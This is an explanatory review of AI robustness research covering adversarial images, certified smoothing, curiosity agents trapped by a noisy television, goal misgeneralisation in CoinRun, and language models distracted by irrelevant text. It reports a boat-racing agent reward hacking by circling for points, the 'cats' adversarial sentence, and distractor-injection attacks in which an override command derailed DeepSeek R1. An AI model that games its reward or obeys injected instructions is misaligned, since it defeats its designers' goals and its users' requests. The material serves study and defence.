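A robust classifier also doesn't necessarily sort images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched those choices at least 85 per cent of the time.

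The figures near 50 per cent sound worse than they are, because the four classifiers had to average about that. Whenever two classifiers disagree and a person has to pick one of their two answers, exactly one classifier matches the person. The design did not guarantee, though, that all four would score close to the average. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to create the images, provide a better measure. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

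### Certified smoothing

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks used to measure it, so a better attack could lower the score. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues proposed a well-known method for building one in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing* (2019).

The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts all the noisy copies slightly. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the copies cover mostly the same range as before, so the share that gets each label cannot change much.

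For noise with standard deviation σ and a winning label with a share *p* of the vote, the label is safe from any change of length less than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The system has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

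The earlier change of 1/255 to each of 150,528 inputs has a length of √150,528/255, or about 1.52, so this guarantee does not cover it. Covering it with the same vote share would require a σ of about 1.2, more than the whole range from black to white. Noise that strong hides most of the detail a classifier needs. A developer therefore has to give up some ordinary accuracy to get a larger guarantee, and also has to run the classifier many times for each image.

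Other certified systems use networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes slightly, instead of using random noise. They are also less accurate than normal models. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists one such network that labelled 78.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 99.5 per cent for the best normal model in Bunzel's comparison. Under attacks of length up to 36/255, it scored 71.3 per cent.

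### Models that take images and text

Many current systems join a language model to a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers that the language model can process along with the user's question. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that deliberate changes to the image reduced the performance of a standard system of this kind to nearly zero. Their experiments used LLaVA, a small open model, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

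Adversarial training made the standard system worse on both ordinary and altered images. It helped only after the researchers replaced the vision encoder with one already adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions. Under strong attack, systems with such encoders answered questions about images 11.7 per cent more accurately than systems with earlier robust encoders, and further adversarial training of the whole system added 4.3 per cent.

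Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs much less computation. They applied strong random transformations to each image before the standard model processed it. Performance under attack rose from nearly zero to about the level of the robust systems, with little loss on ordinary images. But the simulated attacker knew everything about the model except that the images would be transformed. An attacker who knew this could look for changes that survive the transformations. RobustBench warns that defences based on randomness often only make the usual attacks harder to carry out, unless they come with a proof, as smoothing does.

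## Game-playing agents: the noisy television and the moved coin

An image classifier that responds to the wrong thing returns a wrong label, but an agent keeps acting, so an irrelevant object can also waste its time or send it to the wrong place. Two experiments in simple video games show how this happens. They are a more direct test than the image experiments of the claim that AI systems respond only to their stated objectives.

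Both experiments used *reinforcement learning*. The agent, a neural network, receives an image of the game, chooses an action and gets a number called a *reward*. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely.

### A television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could earn a reward of 1 by reaching it. With this reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial, so it had no success to learn from.

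A common solution is to add a reward for curiosity. A second network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. The reward for each step is the squared prediction error,

*r* = ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖²,

where *x* is the current image, *a* the action, *x*′ the next image, *f* the prediction, and *φ* a function that turns an image into a list of numbers. As the second network learns to predict a room, the error there falls and unfamiliar rooms pay better. With this extra reward, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

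The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently after enough training.

A simple screen shows why the television is so attractive. Suppose it has 100 pixels, and each turns black (0) or white (1) at random whenever the agent presses the button. If the network predicts a value *c* for a pixel, its average squared error is

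½*c*² + ½(1 − *c*)² = ¼ + (*c* − ½)².

The best prediction is *c* = ½, which leaves an error of ¼ whichever colour appears. The whole screen therefore gives a curiosity reward of 25 at every press, even after the network has learned all it can. A corridor might give 40 on the first visit, but this falls towards zero as the network learns what the corridor looks like. If the designers multiply the curiosity reward by 0.01 before adding it to the reward for the goal, each press adds 0.25, and four presses give as much reward as finding the goal.

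The agent is distracted because it follows its training signal exactly. The designers wanted it to explore, so they used prediction error to measure how much it had left to discover. That works in a maze where everything is predictable in principle, but a random screen produces prediction errors even though there is nothing to discover.

### Rewards that ignore randomness

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error comes from randomness and subtract it. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next image and its own unavoidable error. On the 100-pixel screen, a perfect estimate would give a reward of 25 − 25 = 0. In simple grid mazes, a television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited, but hardly affected the new agent. The researchers caution that the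 subtraction may be imprecise, especially in unfamiliar places, where an agent most needs a reliable reward.

Another method, random network distillation, trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly generated network for the image the agent is currently seeing, rather than to predict the next image. Each image has one correct output, so the agent soon stops earning a reward for seeing the same image again. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a television could still trap this agent, apparently because it showed so many different images. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer test.

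A third approach rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but *Curiosity-Critic* explains that his version is erratic because a single training update can reduce the error on a random image by chance. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) made it steadier by training another network to estimate what the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the old and new errors, which is zero for the random screen once the prediction error has settled at 25.

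The table compares several methods in a game where a car explores a valley. It shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the car covered. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its position and speed.

| What the agent earns a reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
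| Disagreement among several prediction networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated randomness | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in predicting what the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding improvement led to the smallest loss from noise, but without noise it was well behind the best methods. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because the researchers ran each method only five times and its results varied by about 15 points. The method that subtracts estimated randomness did poorly, even though its designers built it for this problem.

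The method in the last row, which Burda and colleagues used in their maze, learns to ignore anything the agent's actions cannot affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. It fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the screen then responds to the agent's actions. Researchers still use this harder version of the test. In *CIG* (2026), for example, the floor changes to random colours whenever the agent uses the action for dropping an object.

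Hou and colleagues describe the noisy television as an open problem. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent using a more recent method covered every position in a 256 × 256 grid that included a noisy region. This is encouraging, but full coverage shows only that the agent eventually left the noise, not how long the noise delayed it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The agent in the coin experiment received the right reward but still learned the wrong behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to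 a wall.

The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place it could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

How often the agent missed the coin is a poor measure of how strongly it ignored the coin, because a character running right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often accidental collection happens, collected it in 55.5 per cent. Attraction to the coin can therefore explain at most a few percentage points of the trained agent's rate, and even that small difference may come from its greater skill at staying alive.

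Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those values. So one part of the system had learned to value the wall and another had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

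The cause resembles the hospital cue in the X-ray data. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward does not favour either. Going right is probably easier to learn because the network does not have to recognise a coin.

In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

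### Telling the two failures apart

In the maze, the training signal differed from what the designers wanted. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, or *reward hacking* when an agent exploits the difference. In CoinRun, the signal was right but the agent learned behaviour that didn't match it, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour consistently leads to, and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

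An agent's score on its training signal usually distinguishes the two cases. An agent that watches television earns plenty of curiosity reward, while one that runs past the coin earns nothing. A boat-racing agent described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also had a high score. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points in the game. It circled repeatedly in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course.

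*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives Skalse and colleagues' formal condition for the boat's kind of failure. A reward is *hackable* if it ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, as judged by the designers' true standard. The boat earned more points for circling than for finishing the race. The coin reward isn't hackable in this way, because missing the coin never earns more than reaching it.

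Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed reactions without one. In a simple grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent going to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

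The two failures also need different remedies. Raising the coin's value from 10 to 100 would not help if the coin were always at the end, because an agent that only ran right would still collect it. Training in more mazes would not fix the television problem if the televisions in them still gave the agent a reward for every press.

### How much variety the training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more variation reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

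It is surprising that 2 per cent is enough. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits a moved coin about 55 per cent of the time, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of its possible reward during training (0.02 × 0.45). Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily leave such a small loss uncorrected.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training mazes. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, about 10 per cent of training levels also had to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but in a third game 1 per cent was enough.

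Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Picking high-regret mazes therefore makes the rare, informative ones common in training. In the cheese maze, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original mazes were informative, and some worked with fewer.

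The researchers proved that training that keeps worst-case regret near its minimum prevents this failure, but real programs only approximate such training. They must estimate the best possible reward, and in the keys-and-chests game one version estimated it so badly that it did worse than choosing levels at random. The method also needs a way to find or create informative levels with correct rewards. It cannot help if every available level has the coin at the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the training environment does not distinguish that goal from the right one.

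### Are these only toy examples?

These agents were small networks playing simple games, which the researchers set up to make the agents fail. Burda and colleagues built the maze because they did not see the television effect in the ordinary games they tested. We can therefore infer little from the size of the effects about how often larger systems fail in practice.

The noisy-television problem can also occur in unmodified games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found it in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car drives through mazes to reach banks. The banks move at random whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its game score rose because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it explored much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading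 measure of its exploration.

A larger prediction network would not solve this either, since even a perfect one cannot predict a random screen. Today's language models do not usually train on curiosity rewards, so the problem has limited direct relevance to them. The idea of rewarding curiosity is still in use, though, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) discusses the problem when considering how language-model agents should explore.

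Model size could matter more for the moved coin than for the noisy television. A large model that has learned from human text and games might treat a coin as something to collect, even if the coin was always beside the wall in its training levels. But when the training fits several possible goals, prior knowledge only makes one of them more likely, and that could be the wrong one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents settle such open questions. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, 96 of them on two goals in succession, then had each agent choose between the objects in every possible pair from a set of 24. They used some of the pairs to estimate a single score for each object. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent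 would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second.

Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, had found an agent that preferred colour to shape. They trained it on yellow lines, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A general rule that networks prefer shape would have been wrong in this case.

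Brown and Young call their setting a toy and chose it so that they could vary the training systematically. They argue that the question matters for the most advanced AI systems because developers train these in several stages, some meant to shape the system's values. If early preferences persist in those systems too, a final stage with a well-chosen reward may not remove them. That is a reason to test large models for the same effect, but experiments with coloured shapes in small mazes cannot show that it occurs in large models.

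## An irrelevant remark in a mathematics or medical question

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right always worked. Similarly, textbook arithmetic problems rarely contain a number that isn't needed for the answer, so a pupil or a program that finds a way to use every number will usually be correct.

In one problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

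### Two early tests

For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. They wrote many altered versions of each problem and tested models on a sample of 4,000 of them. OpenAI's Codex, prompted with one example of a step-by-step solution, solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of the altered versions.

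Only some of the errors came from using the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. In the added sentence, her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Codex left the 10 out of its calculation, but it also did not account for a bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

Accuracy was 63.1 per cent when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7 per cent when it was on an unrelated one. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, such as Maria's neighbour in a problem about Maria.

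Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every version, but this is a much stricter measure than its average accuracy of 72.4 per cent. With about 40 versions of each problem, a model that made independent errors on 5 per cent of them would get all 40 right only 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

A small part of the fall from 95 per cent may also have had causes other than the irrelevant remark. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so the starting score probably included some luck, and even a harmless change of wording might have lowered it.

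Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided this by generating 50 new versions of each of 100 problems, with different names and numbers, and using the average score on those versions as the baseline. They also tested versions with an extra clause that does affect the answer, which helps separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of a longer problem.

| Model | Baseline | One more relevant clause | One irrelevant clause |
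|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 53.8% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o scored one percentage point lower when a relevant clause was added to the problem and almost 32 points lower when the clause was irrelevant, so the added length explains very little of the larger drop. The smaller models also did worse on longer problems, but their scores fell much more when the extra clause was irrelevant.

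Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models imitate solutions from their training data and do not reason logically, which is a broader conclusion than the results require. They note that models tend to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication. The kiwi answer also fits their conclusion, since "five of them were smaller" resembles the many school problems in which five of something get eaten or lost. But both models that answered 185 wrongly treated the size of the kiwis as relevant and did the rest of the problem correctly, and o1-preview avoided such mistakes in more than three-quarters of the problems.

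These scores are now out of date. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added distractors to questions and tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025. On their measure of lost accuracy, it scored 3.0 on GSMIR, a set of mathematics problems, but 9.4 and 19.0 on altered versions of two general question sets, MMLU and OpenBookQA. So a much newer model can largely ignore added text in simple mathematics and still have trouble with it elsewhere. The researchers also trained a small model to write misleading hints for mathematics problems, which lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points.

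### The sentence about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short pieces of text that would cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, automated the search. According to the technology site The Decoder, GPT-4o proposed sentences, the cheaper model DeepSeek V3 attempted the problems, and another model checked the answers. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1.

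One of these sentences was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." According to the abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, adding it more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The abstract puts the overall increase at more than 300 per cent for R1 and a smaller model derived from it. The size of this increase is not entirely clear, because a 300 per cent increase is a fourfold rise, but The Decoder reports that error rates tripled.

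Either way, the 300 per cent figure is relative to the model's original error rate. Strong models make few errors on easy problems, so even a large relative increase can mean a small loss of accuracy. If a model gets 2 problems in 100 wrong, tripling its error rate lowers its accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent, which is much less than the 32 points GPT-4o lost on the irrelevant clauses.

The cat sentence is an adversarial perturbation, selected because it causes errors, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary stray remark would mislead a model. But it contains nothing technical, and a user could easily write something like it by accident. It also transferred from DeepSeek V3 to another model, which suggests that the weakness isn't unique to DeepSeek V3.

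### Is it a mistake to use every fact?

A reader can reasonably assume that a question mentions facts for a reason, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from sensible interpretations of an odd question.

One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems supports this objection. A customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving food away does not change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, since the word "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer.

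This excuse is much weaker for another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies that come to $291 at today's prices. The task is to work out what he should pay now, and the problem mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. o1-preview reduced every price by 10 per cent and answered $261.90. That is what he would have paid last year, so the answer is wrong whatever the reason for mentioning inflation.

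If models used irrelevant facts only because they assumed that everything mattered, telling them otherwise should solve most of the problem. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", Codex's accuracy on the altered problems rose from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, also recovered about a quarter (from 68.4 to 71.3 per cent, against 80 per cent on the original problems). The assumption that every fact matters therefore probably explains only part of the effect in those models.

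People also make these mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, significantly worse at solving problems. They give no figures, though, and neither they nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report how people score on the problems given to the models. We therefore don't know whether the irrelevant remark about kiwis would lower schoolchildren's scores more or less than GPT-4o's.

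Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* quotes Rajeev and colleagues as writing that "humans ignore" sentences like the one about cats when told to solve the problem. This is plausible, because a fact about sleeping cats has no obvious place in a sum. But a tired pupil could easily subtract the five in the kiwi clause. Such human errors would make the models' errors less strange, but they would not support the claim that AI systems are free of distraction.

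### Medical questions

Irrelevant remarks are harder to identify in medicine than in mathematics. A patient's cat has no bearing on a broken wrist, but it may explain a swollen lymph node near a scratch. A model that learned to ignore all remarks about pets would do better on the wrist case and worse on the lymph node case.

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested models on MedDistractQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They inserted remarks of the kind that come up in real consultations but do not affect the answer, and the models performed worse. *Retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the context, did not prevent this, and neither did *fine-tuning*, or further training, on medical material. Both are common ways of improving medical models, but in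 some cases they lowered performance further.

It makes sense that neither method helped. Both give a model more medical knowledge, but an irrelevant remark can still influence a model that has the knowledge to identify the right treatment. Retrieval also adds text to the context, some of which may be irrelevant.

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) found the same pattern in practice questions for neurosurgeons. Every model tested lost accuracy when the researchers added medical-sounding but uninformative text. Accuracy fell most on neuropathology questions, especially with open-source models. The researchers suggest this is because the field's vocabulary is abstract and many of its words have several meanings.

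Examination questions probably understate how much irrelevant text a hospital system would encounter. Examiners choose what to include, whereas, according to the neurosurgery study, medical records often contain standard phrases and passages copied from earlier notes. But a doctor using a model can ask a follow-up question or notice an odd answer, which a multiple-choice test does not allow for. These results are therefore better evidence that the weakness exists than of how many patients it would affect. They also date from 2025, so the size of the drops may not apply to the newest models.

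### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that writes out more steps has more chances both to identify a fact as irrelevant and to use it in the solution anyway. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' test, the reasoning model o1-preview lost about 15 points to the irrelevant clause and GPT-4o lost about 32. But o1-mini, also a reasoning model, lost 28.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

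Distraction can also make the reasoning longer, which takes more time and computation. Rajeev and colleagues found that their irrelevant sentences at least doubled the length of the response in at least 16 per cent of cases, even when the answer was still correct.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found much larger effects in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (October 2025). They inserted complete tasks into prompts, such as a competition mathematics problem or a coding exercise, with instructions to carry them out. DeepSeek-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, normally scored 63.2 per cent on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, and its responses averaged 1,585 tokens. With a coding task in the prompt, its score fell to 17.1 per cent and its responses averaged 10,601 tokens.

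It would be easy to conclude that the extra reasoning caused the errors, but results for DeepSeek R1 on the same test suggest otherwise:

| Text inserted | Accuracy | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 941 tokens |
| A competition mathematics problem | below 1% | 4,928 tokens |
| Simple arithmetic | below 1% | 1,649 tokens |
| Commands without a reasoning task | below 1% | 542 tokens |

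The plain commands, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, harmed R1's performance as much as the mathematics problem did, and R1's responses to them were shorter than normal. R1 failed because it followed the inserted instructions, whether or not this required much reasoning. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how stray remarks affect a model, since a sentence about kiwis or cats contains no instruction.

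Some models were also much more easily distracted than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99 per cent on this test without insertions and between 84.9 and 89.9 per cent with them. Qwen-3-8B did worse than the smaller Qwen-3-4B, so larger models were not always more resistant. The researchers also found that training a model with rewards for verifiably correct answers, the usual way to improve its reasoning, could make it more susceptible.

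### Up to 128 irrelevant rules

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) found more favourable results. This benchmark tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on simple logic. Each prompt contained a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B, if B then C" and stated that A was true. The model had to say whether the last item in the chain was true. The researchers then mixed in 1 to 128 rules about unrelated items.

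With 32 irrelevant rules, only Llama 3.1 8B fell below 95 per cent accuracy, at 90 per cent. Nine of the 16 models stayed at or above 95 per cent with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Three of the others scored 80 per cent with 128 rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65 per cent with 64 rules, and the researchers did not test it further.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage. Five of the nine reasoning models stayed at or above 95 per cent throughout, as did four of the seven models trained to give short, direct answers.

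However, these scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer in this part of the benchmark was always "True". A program that printed "True" without reading the rules would have scored 100 per cent. In another part, the researchers added a statement that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven direct-answer models scored zero or almost zero, usually because they still answered "True". Four of the seven had stayed at or above 95 per cent with 128 irrelevant rules, but we can infer little from that about whether they ignored the rules or simply gave their usual answer.

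The results for some of the reasoning models are more convincing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules and gave the intended answer to 72.5 per cent of the contradictory prompts, so it was not just answering "True" every time. But each model was tested on only 20 prompts for each number of irrelevant rules, so a model with a perfect score could have a true accuracy as low as about 84 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

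The irrelevant rules were also easy to recognise, because they consisted of random made-up names that did not appear in the chain. A model could discard them by matching names. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, make a similar criticism of earlier mathematics tests and propose distractors that fit the problem better. In one of the earlier tests, a question about the number of cats in a pet shop also gives the humidity. In a better-fitting example, Albert eats two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each, and the problem adds that a medium pizza has 12. He eats 48 slices, but the medium pizza looks relevant to the calculation.

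A model can therefore ignore 128 unrelated rules and still stumble over one well-chosen clause. The number of distractors matters less here than how closely they resemble something relevant. (Very long irrelevant passages may cause problems of their own.)

### Instructions, votes and deletions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that some facts may be irrelevant. With Codex, this recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy but did not noticeably worsen its performance on ordinary problems. Newer models follow instructions better and may benefit more. Showing Codex a worked example that contained an irrelevant fact had a similar effect, raising its accuracy from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent.

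More solved examples don't necessarily help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before giving them the version with it. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, although some weaker models improved considerably.

Shi and colleagues had more success with majority voting. They ran Codex 20 times on each problem, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. This raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1 per cent, compared with 96 per cent on the originals. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7 per cent of the altered problems, so the irrelevant sentence hardly ever made a problem impossible for Codex, but it made the right answer less frequent. Voting takes 20 times as much computation as a single run, and it fails when a wrong answer is the most common one.

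Breaking the problem into smaller questions first also helped. With this method and voting together, Codex scored 93.4 per cent on the altered problems and 99 per cent on the originals. But it still solved every version of fewer than half of the problems.

Another option is to rewrite the question before the model answers it. *EXCISE* (2026) does this for medical questions by finding and removing the distracting sentences. This could work well, but the software might also remove a relevant detail, such as a remark about a cat when the patient has a scratch.

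Side remarks can also help a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), when Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top responses included "love" and "football". When the prompt first mentioned that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top responses shifted to words such as "Spanish". But text on an unrelated topic slightly lowered the model's score for the correct word, though not in the version trained to follow instructions. Removing everything except the question would remove useful hints as well as distractions.

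### Training against distractors

If models use irrelevant facts because their training problems contained hardly any, the obvious remedy is to include more of them in training. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on one another, which let them control how many distractors each problem contained. The distractors led models to choose the wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Training with strong distractors improved performance on problems both similar to and unlike those in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report gains of more than 50 points against their hardest inserted tasks after training on examples of such attacks.

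A fixed set of distractors has a drawback, because a model can learn to recognise those particular distractors. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues therefore had the model write new ones as it improved. The same model plays two roles. As the adversary, it writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is

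*r* = *p* − *p*ₕ,

where *p* is the share of correct answers without the hint and *p*ₕ the share with it. Suppose the model solves a problem in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and in 3 of 8 with it. The adversary then earns 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If the model solves a problem only once in 8 attempts to begin with, the adversary can earn at most 0.125. It therefore earns most from hints that spoil problems the model could otherwise solve. The reasoner, meanwhile, earns rewards for correct answers in both conditions.

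This improved the models' mathematics even on tests without hints. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 47.8 to 58.0 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget raised it to 53.7, so only about 4 of the 10 points are due to the new method. The other two models in the study scored 5.5 and 3.8 points higher than with ordinary training. Hints written in advance, even by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than hints that changed during training.

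The evidence that the method reduces distraction is more mixed. The trained Qwen3-4B lost less accuracy to distractors in the altered MMLU questions (4.9, down from 9.4) and in OpenBookQA (16.2, down from 19.0). On the GSMIR mathematics problems, its loss was 3.1, compared with 3.0 before training, though a loss that small left little room for improvement. The comparison did not include a model with ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on the other two sets came from the adversary.

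The hints may also have taught the slightly different skill of checking whether an argument is valid. Most were half-true continuations of the mathematics that led towards a wrong solution. The kiwi clause is a true statement that has no bearing on the total, so it contains no bad argument to detect.

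## Long irrelevant text before a question

A chatbot or agent usually receives more than the user's question. Its context may also include search results, program logs and an hour of earlier conversation, most of it irrelevant to the question. In arithmetic, a single irrelevant remark was enough to spoil many answers. Yet pages of gibberish barely change the average score of a strong recent model, although they do change its answers to particular questions. Text that resembles useful evidence can do far more harm than gibberish.

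### Attention as a weighted average

In a language model, *attention* is a calculation that combines information from different tokens. Many small units called *heads* perform it, in one layer after another. For the token it is processing, a head computes a score for each token in the context so far, then converts the scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)].

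The weights always sum to one. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the head's output is a weighted average of numbers computed from those lists.

Attention in a language model has little in common with human attention beyond the name. A reader can skip a page, but a standard attention head gives even the least relevant token some weight, because exp(*s*) is never zero. The model also has no equivalent of fatigue, since the weights depend on the tokens and the trained model, not on how long the model has been running. But any weight on irrelevant tokens leaves less for the relevant ones.

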